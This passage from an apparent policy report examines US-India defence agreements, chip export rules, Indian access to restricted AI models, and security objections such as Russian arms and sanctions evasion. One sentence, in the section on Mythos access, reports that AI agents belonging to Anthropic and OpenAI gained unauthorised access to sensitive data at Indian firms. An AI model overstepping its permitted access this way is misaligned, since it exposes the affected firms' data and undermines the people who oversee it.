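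The 2018 Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement (COMCASA) covers encryption equipment. American policy requires such an agreement before the United States sells a system that contains its military encryption. India had none when it bought American P-8I patrol aircraft and C-130J transports, so they came with commercial-grade radios. Rosen and Jackson found that P-8I crews could not join secure voice networks or share a common tactical picture with American forces. According to the Heritage Foundation's *COMCASA*, the agreement allows the United States to supply the secure equipment and send data to the Indian military in real time. Such agreements usually require the recipient to account for the encryption material under agreed standards.

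The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and India's defence ministry signed the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA) in October 2020. It covers maps, sea charts, flight data and satellite intelligence. An Indian official quoted in Defense News' *India, US sign intel-sharing agreement amid tension with neighboring China* (2020) expected it to make the Indian military's automated systems more accurate. Rosen and Jackson, who wrote before India signed and relied on South Korea's version, expected BECA to forbid selling the data or passing it to third parties. They also expected each data feed to need a further arrangement.

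In August 2024 the two defence ministries added two smaller arrangements. The first is a non-binding understanding on security of supply, under which each side will ask its companies to give priority to the other's defence orders. The second allows India to post liaison officers to American military commands, beginning with Special Operations Command in Florida. These posts are the nearest existing equivalent to placing Indian engineers in an American AI laboratory, though a liaison officer represents India and doesn't help to run the command.

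### Why India took so long to sign

AIN's *India Signs Defense Logistics Pact with U.S* (2016) reports that LEMOA was under discussion for 12 years, and BECA took more than a decade. Party politics doesn't explain the delay. Carnegie Endowment noted in 2016 that LEMOA had been under consideration since 2002 and that governments led by both the BJP and Congress had left it unsigned.

Indian critics feared that the agreements would lead to American bases or an alliance. They also thought the exchange was unequal, because American ships were more likely to refuel in India than Indian ships were to refuel in America. Political pressure had already forced Prime Minister Chandra Shekhar to stop American transport aircraft refuelling in Mumbai during the 1991 Gulf War. COMCASA also raised fears that American communications equipment could reveal the positions of Indian ships and aircraft to Pakistan.

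Rosen and Jackson reply that these agreements are routine. The United States had logistics agreements with 88 countries and mapping agreements with 57, and the signatories included South Africa and Indonesia, both members of the Non-Aligned Movement. American officials can adjust a data feed so that India and Pakistan never see each other's information. American law also makes such agreements hard to avoid, because a US commander who hands over fuel or maps without a statute and an agreement that authorize the transfer may break the law, even if both sides benefit.

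They regret that ministers and heads of state took up agreements that a one-star or three-star officer normally concludes. That complaint is only partly fair, because access to ports is a political question for a country that avoids alliances, whoever signs the agreement. They also judge Indian objections mainly from the standpoint of American law. Even if the text lets India refuse a request, Washington could respond by delaying the next delivery of equipment or intelligence.

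India obtained changes to the standard agreements. It signed neither the Logistics Support Agreement nor the Communications and Information Security Memorandum of Agreement under its standard name, according to a 2018 explainer in ThePrint. Paul (2025), in India's *Journal of Defence Studies*, calls the versions India signed "customised" agreements. When India signed COMCASA, Indian officials said that data from the equipment could not be shared with anyone else without India's consent, which addressed the concern about Pakistan.

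The value of the other changes is harder to judge. Rosen and Jackson describe the freedom to refuse a logistics request as normal in agreements of this type, so the clause giving India that freedom may be less of a concession than it looks. India may have gained mainly a new name and a public reassurance, which still helped a government that had to defend the agreement at home. An AI project could easily offer similar concessions, but it could not wait 12 years for a signature if its members expected AGI within a few years.

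### The agreements in use

India and the United States signed BECA four months after a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian soldiers. The US Institute of Peace wrote that the agreement would help India get American geospatial intelligence in real time. Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that the United States had given India some information about the border crisis, along with cold-weather clothing and other equipment.

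In March 2023, U.S. News & World Report reported, based on unnamed sources, that American intelligence on Chinese positions and troop strength had helped Indian soldiers repel a Chinese advance in December 2022. The White House did not confirm the report. If it is accurate, the agreements had become useful in combat by then.

In these cases, however, the United States and India were both worried about China. No agreement obliged the United States to help, and none would oblige it to send India an image of a Pakistani airfield. India also had every reason to guard the American secrets it received, so these cases are weaker evidence of how it would treat a secret it could sell or use to build something of its own.

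The two governments widened their plans again in October 2025, during their dispute over tariffs and Russian oil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Defence Minister Rajnath Singh signed a ten-year framework in Kuala Lumpur, following similar ones from 2005 and 2015. The U.S. Department of Defense's fact sheet, *Framework for the US-India Major Defense Partnership*, covers joint work on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and "appropriate access" for each other's forces. New India Abroad's *U.S., India outline deeper military integration in new defense framework* also lists closer cooperation on intelligence and tracking objects in space, and faster joint production of weapons. The framework records only what the armed forces "plan to" do, and any secret they share still depends on GSOMIA and the agreements that followed it.

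### Three items on their way to India

If the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sends a satellite image of a Chinese airfield to an Indian air base, BECA permits the exchange, and a further arrangement under it would specify the type of data. If the image travels over American military equipment, COMCASA covers the encryption. When the image arrives, GSOMIA requires India to mark it as American, give it an equivalent Indian classification, and show it only to cleared people who need it for their work.

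This protection also restricts new uses of the image. An Indian officer could not show it to a Japanese colleague at a Quad exercise without written American consent. India has a separate secrecy agreement with Japan, the *Agreement Concerning Security Measures for the Protection of Classified Military Information* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), but it doesn't give India the right to pass on an American secret. The air force also could not give the image to Sarvam to train a model that recognises aircraft, because that would involve a new purpose and a new, private recipient.

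Suppose the United States wants to share a classified report evaluating how well a new American AI model finds security holes in a power grid. If the Pentagon wrote or commissioned the report, GSOMIA covers it. The United States could give it to India's defence ministry, and perhaps to a cleared official elsewhere in the Indian government whose duties required it. If a civilian agency produced the report, GSOMIA would cover it only if it was also under the Pentagon's control. Otherwise the two governments would need another arrangement, even if the findings were the same.

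That gap is a problem because the Indian officials who would most want the report are probably civilians, since the electronics ministry, not the defence ministry, oversees the IndiaAI Mission. GSOMIA also allows visits involving access to secrets only for official military cooperation, so it would be a poor basis for sending Indian civilian engineers to an American laboratory to test a model themselves. If the model's maker ran the tests and nobody classified the results, the results would be a commercial secret, which the company could share under an ordinary contract.

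Model weights are the hardest case. Suppose an American company sends its weights to Tata Consultancy Services' planned HyperVault data centre, which would run the model for Indian customers. No defence agreement covers the transfer. GSOMIA doesn't apply to a company's commercial product, and BECA covers only geospatial data. COMCASA could protect the weights during delivery if they went over American military equipment, but not after they arrived. The company would have to rely on its contract, Indian law and whatever conditions American export rules imposed.

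If the Pentagon had commissioned the model or taken control of it, GSOMIA would cover the weights as well. Because the data centre is privately owned, the industrial annex would also have to apply. India would need to approve the site, clear its staff and inspect it periodically.

Even then, GSOMIA's 2002 rules would leave a lot unsettled. They require the recipient to limit the number of copies and mark each one, and they describe how to destroy secret documents by burning or shredding them. But a large model runs across the memory of many machines at once, and its weights normally have to be decrypted inside the chips. The agreement also doesn't specify who may query a secret model, whether its answers are secret, or who would control a version that Indian engineers adapted to work better in Hindi.

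If GSOMIA ended, India would still have to protect the weights, but the agreement has no clause requiring India to return or delete them. The weights of an AGI system might be as useful to India a year after a quarrel with the United States as on the day they arrived, whereas an image of an airfield loses most of its value within weeks.

### What a joint AI project would still need

GSOMIA is a useful starting point because it already has rules on vetting, sites and visits. But each government applies them mainly to its own people and buildings, so they work better for passing secrets between two separate organisations than for a laboratory where Indians and Americans work together.

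| Requirement | What GSOMIA provides | What a joint AI project would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of clearances | Each government vouches for its own officials before they receive a secret | A right for people with Indian clearances to work at an American site every day, and the reverse |
| Facility accreditation | Each government approves and inspects its own contractors' sites | A common standard for data centres that hold model weights |
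| Inspection rights | Security officials may visit, after consultation, to examine the other side's procedures | Checks at short notice, and access to records of who used or copied the weights |
| Personnel vetting | A background check on loyalty, honesty and character | Shared criteria, repeat checks during employment, and a rule for staff from third countries |

American officials would also judge India for themselves. An older Pentagon handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes on-site surveys that check whether a foreign recipient can protect military secrets. Officials surveying India for an AI project would have to consider the Russian equipment in its armed forces as a possible source of leaks.

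GSOMIA's consent rule would be cumbersome in a project with many members. If ten governments contributed classified data to one training set under GSOMIA's terms, any of them would need the consent of the other nine to put the whole set to a new use. They would do better to sign one agreement covering all of them, with a project authority that could approve new uses.

The United States has signed agreements designed for joint development, including one with Spain in February 2002 to develop, test and support technology for warships that use Aegis, the American system of radars and missile controls. The two defence ministries set up a council that makes decisions unanimously. Projects normally have an American director and a Spanish deputy, and staff from one country can work in the other's facilities. Each project has its own security instructions and classification guide.

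India could reasonably ask for the same structure, and the unanimity rule would give it more say than it would have as a non-founding member in Forethought's design. But the agreement with Spain, a NATO ally, forbids supplying source code under any circumstances, and weights are to an AI system roughly what source code is to ordinary software. If India's agreement followed this precedent, India could work jointly with Americans and have a formal say in that work without receiving the weights.

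A project would also need authority under American law. Congress has passed specific laws for sharing logistics, maps and encryption, and others for joint defence research. A military AI project might fit the joint research laws, but a mostly civilian one that sold its services to the world would probably need a new law, which would give Congress a say in whether India joined.

### The quarrel over inspections

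The deepest Indian objection is to American officials checking what India does with equipment it has bought. The Arms Export Control Act requires countries that buy American weapons to agree to keep them secure, use them only for agreed purposes, and not pass them on. The United States verifies these promises through end-use monitoring, and signed an agreement with India on this monitoring in 2009.

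Many Indians saw this as an intrusion on sovereignty. India had paid for the weapons, and a foreign inspector at an Indian base might learn far more than where a missile was. Rosen and Jackson cite a retired Indian naval officer, P.K. Ghosh, who wrote that India signed reluctantly, under much American pressure, and only after being assured that inspectors would stay away from its military bases.

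Defenders of the inspections say that American law requires them and that they aren't aimed at India. Monitoring also helps the United States keep its international commitments not to spread weapons to countries without a legitimate need for them. An American official could add that India is free to buy elsewhere. These arguments explain why Washington asks for inspections, but accepting them is still a burden for India, which is why the compromise over bases mattered.

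That compromise would be difficult to repeat for AI. An army can move a missile off its base for an inspector to count, but a data centre cannot be moved. Counting would also do little to detect theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors would need to examine the site or its computer records. Remote monitoring would spare India the visits, but it could give Americans a continuous view of an Indian facility's activity, which some in Delhi might like even less.

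India could ask for Indian inspectors at the American data centres in an AI project, which would be a better position than refusing inspections altogether. GSOMIA offers a precedent because its security visits are reciprocal, so Indian officials may examine American procedures on the same terms. The Pentagon would probably resist, but members would find it easier to accept checks by a project inspectorate that covered every site, including those in the United States, than checks by Americans alone.

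## Access to advanced chips and restricted AI models

India can buy most American AI technology from companies without a defence agreement. But Washington decides which countries may buy the best chips, and it has ranked India in two very different ways since January 2025. Access to the most dangerous AI models became an issue in 2026 and depends on the companies as well as the governments.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

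On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for AI Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and the chance of approval would have depended on the buyer's country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, describes three groups. A US-led group would have had almost unrestrained access to American technology, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. The dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could have bought chips up to a limit. The US-led group had 18 members, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Business Standard's *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to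 hurt India*.

The limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), an official measure of a chip's computing power, for the three years from 2025 to 2027. That is roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these export controls, would normally have approved licences up to the limit and refused them after it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *The Parting Blow* that India would get the same allocation as the Solomon Islands. A government's security commitments to Washington could as much as double its country's limit, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

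A data-centre company could avoid the limit by meeting American security and compliance standards and becoming a "national validated end user", whose chips would not count towards the country's total. An Indian company with this status could have installed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025) noted that the 2027 figure was about three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known AI cluster. In return, Washington would have gained influence over how the company did business. Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients that applicants would have to reassess their dealings with arms-embargoed countries, which for an Indian firm would include Russia.

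The Indian government's 38,000 GPUs would have used about three quarters of the national allocation if they were all H100s. The first phase of Tata's HyperVault, at about 67,000 chips, would have exceeded the allocation unless its operator got special status. Ashok Chandak, who heads the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, told Business Standard that he expected little harm at first but an "adverse impact from 2027". He also objected that American cloud companies would have an advantage over Indian ones. The American companies could get a worldwide authorisation, although they could put no more than 7% of their computing capacity in any one middle-tier country.

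American experts quoted in the same article attributed India's rank to its closeness to Russia and to doubts about how well it could control sensitive technology. The lack of a defence treaty doesn't explain the rank. Poland is a NATO ally and was in the middle tier, while Hughes Hubbard & Reed list Ireland, which is militarily neutral, among the low-risk countries with the best terms. In 2018 BIS had put India in Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The title of that rule, *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018), tied the decision to India's defence status. Seven years later, another administration still ranked India below Britain, Japan, Germany and other members of the same group.

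### What governs chip sales to India now

On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. India's access to chips depended on that promise for the next 18 months. The export regulations still required a licence worldwide, but India was not in any of the country groups for which BIS was enforcing the requirement. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explained in July 2026 that BIS was enforcing it only for those groups and for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed places.

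Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Commerce Department officials drafted a much stricter replacement, which would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a direct replacement and would write new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

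BIS released the new rule in mid-November 2026, within a day of the Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco, and it took effect on 19 November. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and a separate control on exporting the weights of advanced models. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

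India is not on the list, so an ordinary Indian buyer needs no licence. G42's planned supercomputer in India also needs none, but the project depends on Washington continuing to leave India off the list.

| Country | Tier in the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence for advanced chips since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | top | not needed |
| Japan | top | not needed |
| India | middle | not needed |
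| Singapore | middle | needed, unless the user belongs to a US-based company |
| United Arab Emirates | middle | needed, except for government agencies and approved companies |

India has therefore gone from being treated worse than Japan and Britain to being treated the same on the basic question of who needs a licence. It is also treated better than Singapore, which had just signed the San Francisco Declaration as a founder of Pax Silica. Membership evidently didn't protect Singapore, so India's own signature probably isn't why it escaped the licence requirement.

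The UAE has more limited access than India, but its rights are written into American regulations, while India's access depends on the absence of a restriction. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Group A:5, citing its military cooperation against Iran, its investments in the United States and its export controls. UAE government agencies, G42 and G42's subsidiary Core42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence. To keep this privilege, the two companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. India has accepted no such condition.

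Indian data centres still face one check that applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country. The exporter must be able to show that the data centre has checked who owns its customers. If the operator doesn't give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows a licence is needed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Operators that already sell this much computing to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. An Indian company that rents out American chips must therefore share its customer records with foreign suppliers or risk losing those suppliers, even though India itself is not restricted.

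Washington's right to make this demand is open to dispute. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, and it had asked Congress for new authority through a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. A court challenge or a change of personnel could change the rule.

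The rule puts new restrictions on factories that make advanced chips for designers without approved or authorised status. Chip designers based in India, unlike those based in Israel, can qualify as authorised because India belongs to the relevant country groups. The benefit is small for now because India designs few chips of this kind, but it would matter if an Indian company tried to design an alternative to Nvidia's.

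Washington also promotes AI exports. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. An Indian city could get an American-built health or transport system this way. But the programme only lets foreign countries buy finished technology and offers them no role in developing the models.

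### Who got Mythos and Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. About 40 companies, mostly American, had early access, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. The Indian government raised the matter in talks with Washington that month, and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, asked banks to prepare for attacks.

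In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first participants were in the United States and Britain, and that the new group included India. Four Indian government bodies were "understood to have received access", including CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, and the centre that protects critical infrastructure. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* said some Indian IT companies might have limited access if they formed small teams of engineers doing advanced AI work.

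These reports seem to have been premature. On 13 July S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry said that India was still discussing access with Anthropic and the US authorities. Meanwhile, CERT-In was testing software with other models, which offered about 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). IANS gave US export restrictions as the main obstacle. That is puzzling, because BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the control on model weights, and Anthropic runs Mythos on servers outside CERT-In's control without handing over the weights. The obstacle may have been an informal American request to Anthropic, but neither side has published the terms.

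By the autumn, CERT-In had "recently received access" to Mythos, according to a senior official quoted in The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The newspaper described the agency as having been "in contention" for access in June, which supports Krishnan's account. CERT-In was running small experiments on limited data because it didn't want to expose government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers. It had reason to be cautious, having recently found that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to sensitive data at Indian firms. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

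India's caution explains part of the delay. In July the electronics ministry told other ministries to hold off using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for cybersecurity, and it rejected a finance ministry proposal to use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Zee News' *अभी जल्दबाजी न करें मंत्रालय*, a Hindi report citing ThePrint. Officials didn't know what records the companies would keep or whether the data would leave India. They said the instruction wasn't a permanent ban. India was asking Washington for another powerful American model at the same time.

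Indian banks would benefit from Mythos because many of them run old software, but none is publicly known to have it. Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* reports that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, advised the institutions it regulates to prepare for threats linked to the model. Banks can follow that advice without using Mythos.

OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, reached India in a restricted form. OpenAI first released it to a limited number of organisations in September 2026 and planned to then offer it to paying users with extra safeguards against cyber misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and no Indian body is publicly known to be among them. Indian subscribers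 therefore get the same version as subscribers elsewhere, so their access is little evidence of how Washington ranks India.

OpenAI also started processing some Indian requests inside the country on 12 November, which helps banks and other businesses that must keep data in India. The service covers only text and only GPT-6 Luna, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026). OpenAI also recently added in-country processing in Australia and Japan. It is therefore apparently willing to keep a commercial model's weights in India, though it hasn't done so with Astra.

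### How far India is trusted

India's access to chips is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because the Trump administration also wants to sell chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200, a newer chip than the H100, to China. An administration willing to consider such sales to its main rival can let India buy freely without regarding it as a close partner. The Biden administration had roughly the same information about India but put it in the middle tier. The two administrations differed mainly in how willing they were to restrict sales.

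Mythos is a better comparison for an AGI project because the model itself is sensitive. India got access roughly six months after the launch, later than Britain, and apparently for one agency's small experiments. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was embedding engineers in the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. India has no similar arrangement. If access to a joint project followed this pattern, Indian officials could test a model that ran elsewhere, some months after American and British officials did.

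But the pattern comes from a single model, and at least three parties shaped it. Anthropic chose its partners, US officials took part in the talks, and India's ministry was cautious about foreign models. Outsiders can't tell which of them caused most of the delay. The United States also hasn't publicly agreed or refused to let India hold the weights of a restricted model, the decision that would matter most to an AGI project.

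The chip rights in Intelsat for AGI are also less attractive to India because it can already buy frontier chips without a licence. Those rights would still be valuable as insurance against new US restrictions. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can add a country to the licence list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An Indian data centre takes years to build, and Washington could change the terms for its chips in much less time.

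## Russia, re-exports and other security objections to India

According to American experts, the Biden administration put India in the middle tier for AI chips because of its closeness to Russia and doubts about how well it could control sensitive technology. Both objections would come up again if India applied to join an AGI project. Canada and the United States would have a third, because since 2023 each has publicly linked Indian agents to a plot against a Sikh activist on its soil.

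### Russian weapons in Indian service

Russia supplied 70% of India's arms imports in 2011–15 but only 40% in 2021–25, according to Chronicle India's *India Remains World's Second-Largest Arms Importer* (2026), which summarises figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Rozana Spokesman's *India Second-Largest Arms Importer Globally in 2021–25* gives 51% for 2016–20. France now supplies 29% and Israel 15%, which leaves 16% for all other countries, including the United States, the source of 42% of the world's arms exports (SIPRI, 2026). India's total arms imports fell by 4% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, so the volume of Russian arms it received fell by about a quarter.

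SIPRI attributes the fall in India's total arms imports partly to the country's growing ability to make its own weapons, according to a passage quoted in *India's Arms Imports*, published by India's World. Some of that production still depends on Russia. India makes Su-30 fighters, T-90 tanks and BMP-2 armoured vehicles under Russian licences, and BrahMos cruise missiles through a joint venture with Russia. SIPRI's shares also measure deliveries rather than weapons in service, so they don't show how much India's existing equipment depends on Russia. A fighter delivered in 2005 may need Russian parts for decades.

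The S-400, a mobile Russian air-defence system, is the purchase that has caused India the most trouble with Washington. Its radar can spot targets up to 600 km away, and its missiles can reach 400 km. India ordered five squadrons in 2018 for $5.43 billion. By August 2026 it had four, with the fifth due by November, according to Financial Express' *India to double S-400 fleet?* A retired Indian air marshal claims that an S-400 shot down a Pakistani surveillance aircraft from 314 km away in the May 2025 clash.

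India has been buying more Russian weapons since Vladimir Putin visited New Delhi in December 2025. During the visit, he and Modi agreed to encourage joint production in India of spare parts for Russian-made weapons, for India's forces and later for export. The Bulgarian outlet Eurocom (2026), citing the Hindustan Times, reported that in February 2026 the defence ministry approved an order for 288 more S-400 missiles, worth about $1 billion, and a yearly maintenance contract. Russia then offered five more S-400 squadrons for over 500 billion rupees, roughly five times the price of the missiles. A cabinet committee will decide once the two countries agree on the cost, according to Hindustan Times' *India moves to buy 5 more S-400s after Op Sindoor success* (2026).

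Making spare parts at home would leave India less dependent on shipments from Russia, which is at war. It would probably also bring more Russian engineers to Indian factories and keep them there longer, which American security officials would prefer to avoid.

### How Turkey lost the F-35

A stealth aircraft such as the American F-35 is hard to detect because its shape and coating return little radar energy. The amount varies with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency, and air forces keep those details secret. If one country operated both F-35s and Russian-made S-400s, the S-400s' radars could record the aircraft's radar returns on hundreds of ordinary flights, and the recordings might reach Moscow through the people who maintain the system.

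The Pentagon made this argument to Turkey, a NATO ally. Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reports that Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 1999, put $175 million into its development and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 of its components. In December 2017 Turkey finalised the purchase of S-400s for an estimated $2.5 billion. The first shipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the Trump administration announced Turkey's removal from the programme. Turkey had disputed the danger and proposed a joint technical group to examine it, but Washington refused.

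This precedent matters for AI because Belfield models an allied AI partnership on the F-35 programme. Turkey had a mutual defence treaty with the United States, twenty years in the programme and a large place in its supply chain, yet it lost its membership within a week. India would start with none of these protections. However, Washington could remove Turkey easily because Turkey's jets had never left the United States, where six remain in storage. Washington could not take back model weights that a partner had already copied.

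Turkey may now return to the F-35 programme. On 1 December 2026 Trump said it had agreed to give up its S-400s and would receive F-35s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s*. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he and the secretary of state would first have to verify that Turkey no longer had the systems, and a 2019 law forbids the sale while it does. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, maintains that Turkey also needs Moscow's approval to pass them to a third country. India would probably need the same approval to give up its own S-400s, which it has shown no wish to do since the clash with Pakistan.

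Washington doesn't treat all Russian equipment this way. Greece, another NATO member, has operated the older Russian S-300 for decades and is buying F-35s. In February 2025, with Modi beside him, Trump said he was paving the way for India to get the F-35, although India already had S-400s.

The physical part of the worry mostly does not apply to AI, because a radar in Punjab cannot collect information about a model running in a Mumbai data centre. The remaining risk comes from people and networks. For example, the Indian air force might run a shared model on computers connected to those that Russian technicians service. A project could forbid that arrangement without asking India to give up any missiles.

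### Why Washington has not sanctioned India

The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) of 2017 lets the president punish foreign governments, companies and individuals for "significant" deals with Russia's defence and intelligence sectors. Derek Grossman (2026) explained in *Foreign Policy* that the law doesn't define "significant" and that penalties apply only after the administration decides such a deal has taken place. The administration must then impose at least five penalties from a list. Trump's first administration used the law against China's military procurement department in 2018, over purchases of Russian fighters and S-400 air defence systems, and against Turkey's defence procurement agency in December 2020.

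The penalties on Turkey banned American export licences for its defence procurement agency, restricted the agency's access to loans and denied visas to some officials, but did not apply to the armed forces or wider economy, according to Anadolu Agency's *What are CAATSA sanctions and what could lifting them mean for Türkiye?* In India, the obvious target would be the defence ministry, which also receives American military secrets under GSOMIA, the 2002 secrecy agreement. The IndiaAI Mission belongs to a different ministry, so sanctions of this kind need not stop it from buying chips.

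India bought the S-400, as Turkey did, but has faced no penalty. A State Department official said in March 2020 that CAATSA had no country-specific waivers and that the secretary of state had made no determination about any Indian transaction, as Jane's reported in *No CAATSA guarantees for India despite growing defence-trade ties with US*. That December another official, R. Clarke Cooper, said the sanctions were meant to prevent "significant addition of high-level, high-tech Russian systems", not to punish a partner for maintaining old Russian equipment, according to ThePrint's *No blanket waiver of CAATSA sanctions for buying Russian/Chinese arms*. That distinction covers spare parts for India's older Russian equipment but not the S-400.

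Grossman writes that neither the first Trump administration nor Biden's formally exempted India from CAATSA sanctions. Both gave enforcement a low priority because they wanted India's help in countering China. Shephard Media's *US waives CAATSA threat, hoping for quid pro quo Indian orders* reported a waiver after the House of Representatives adopted an amendment in July 2022, but one chamber of Congress cannot waive a law.

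India is therefore safe from CAATSA sanctions only as long as Washington chooses not to impose them, and five more squadrons would force Washington to make that choice again. Grossman expected Trump's July 2026 promise to lift Turkey's sanctions to encourage India and other buyers of Russian arms. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions* reported that Turkey's sanctions were still in place in October, and Trump gave no date for lifting them.

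The unequal treatment has annoyed Turkey. Its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, complained in November that other countries had bought Russian weapons without facing similar restrictions, according to the Greek site Dnews. If an AGI project admitted India under a security standard, any applicant rejected for having Russian arms would make the same complaint.

### Goods that went on to Russia

In October 2024 the United States sanctioned nearly 400 companies and people, including 19 Indian companies and two Indian citizens, for helping Russia's war effort. The State Department accused Ascend Aviation India of sending more than 700 shipments to Russian companies in a year, some of them containing aircraft parts of American origin. It accused Futrevo, another Indian company, of supplying $1.4 million worth of electronic components to a maker of Russia's Orlan drones.

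These are small sums for a war, and neither case involved AI. Bloomberg reported a more serious case that same month. Using trade data, it found that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Each server of that model holds eight chips of the H100's class, so the full shipment would contain nearly 8,900 chips, almost a quarter as many as the Indian government's AI programme had in early 2026.

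Bloomberg traced the servers back through India to Malaysia. The November 2026 chip rule, which is aimed at resale to China, requires a licence for Malaysia but not for India. A trader who wanted to send American chips to Russia would still find an ordinary purchase easier in India than in Malaysia.

India's foreign ministry responded to the 2024 sanctions by saying that the companies had broken no Indian law and promising to make exporters more aware of the rules. The claim is probably accurate, because India enforces United Nations sanctions but not those that the United States or Europe imposes alone. This gap is a security problem because exporters could send American AI hardware to Russia even if Indian customs officers applied every relevant law.

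An AGI project would need India to make re-export without permission an offence under Indian law. India tightened its export laws to win trust after its 1998 nuclear tests. Washington can also now threaten whole countries as well as individual companies, because a 2026 American law allows tariffs of up to 100% on the biggest buyers of Russian oil and gas and on countries that help Russia evade sanctions. Trump suspended those measures in October but can restore them at any time, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Eases Russian Oil Sanctions That Could Have Triggered 100% Tariffs*.

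### The Pannun and Nijjar cases

Some Sikhs are campaigning for an independent state, Khalistan, in what is now the Indian state of Punjab. India regards the campaign as a threat and has designated two of the campaign's leaders abroad, Gurpatwant Singh Pannun in New York and Hardeep Singh Nijjar in Canada, as terrorists. Each was a citizen of the country he lived in.

In 2023 an Indian man, Nikhil Gupta, paid $15,000 to have Pannun killed, but the supposed hit man was an undercover American officer. Gupta pleaded guilty in February 2026, and on 20 November a Manhattan judge sentenced him to 235 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man gets 19½ years in prison for plot to kill Sikh separatist* (2026). Mint's *Nikhil Gupta sentenced to over 19 years in US prison*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the judge called the plot an attack on American sovereignty.

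Gupta was an intermediary, as his own lawyer argued. In October 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Vikash Yadav, whom it described as an Indian government employee, with directing the plot. American prosecutors say he worked for India's external intelligence agency. Yadav remains in India, according to CBS News' *Man who plotted to assassinate Sikh political dissident in NYC is sentenced*, so no court has tested the evidence against him. India denies involvement. In January 2025 its home ministry announced that an official inquiry had recommended legal action against an unnamed person.

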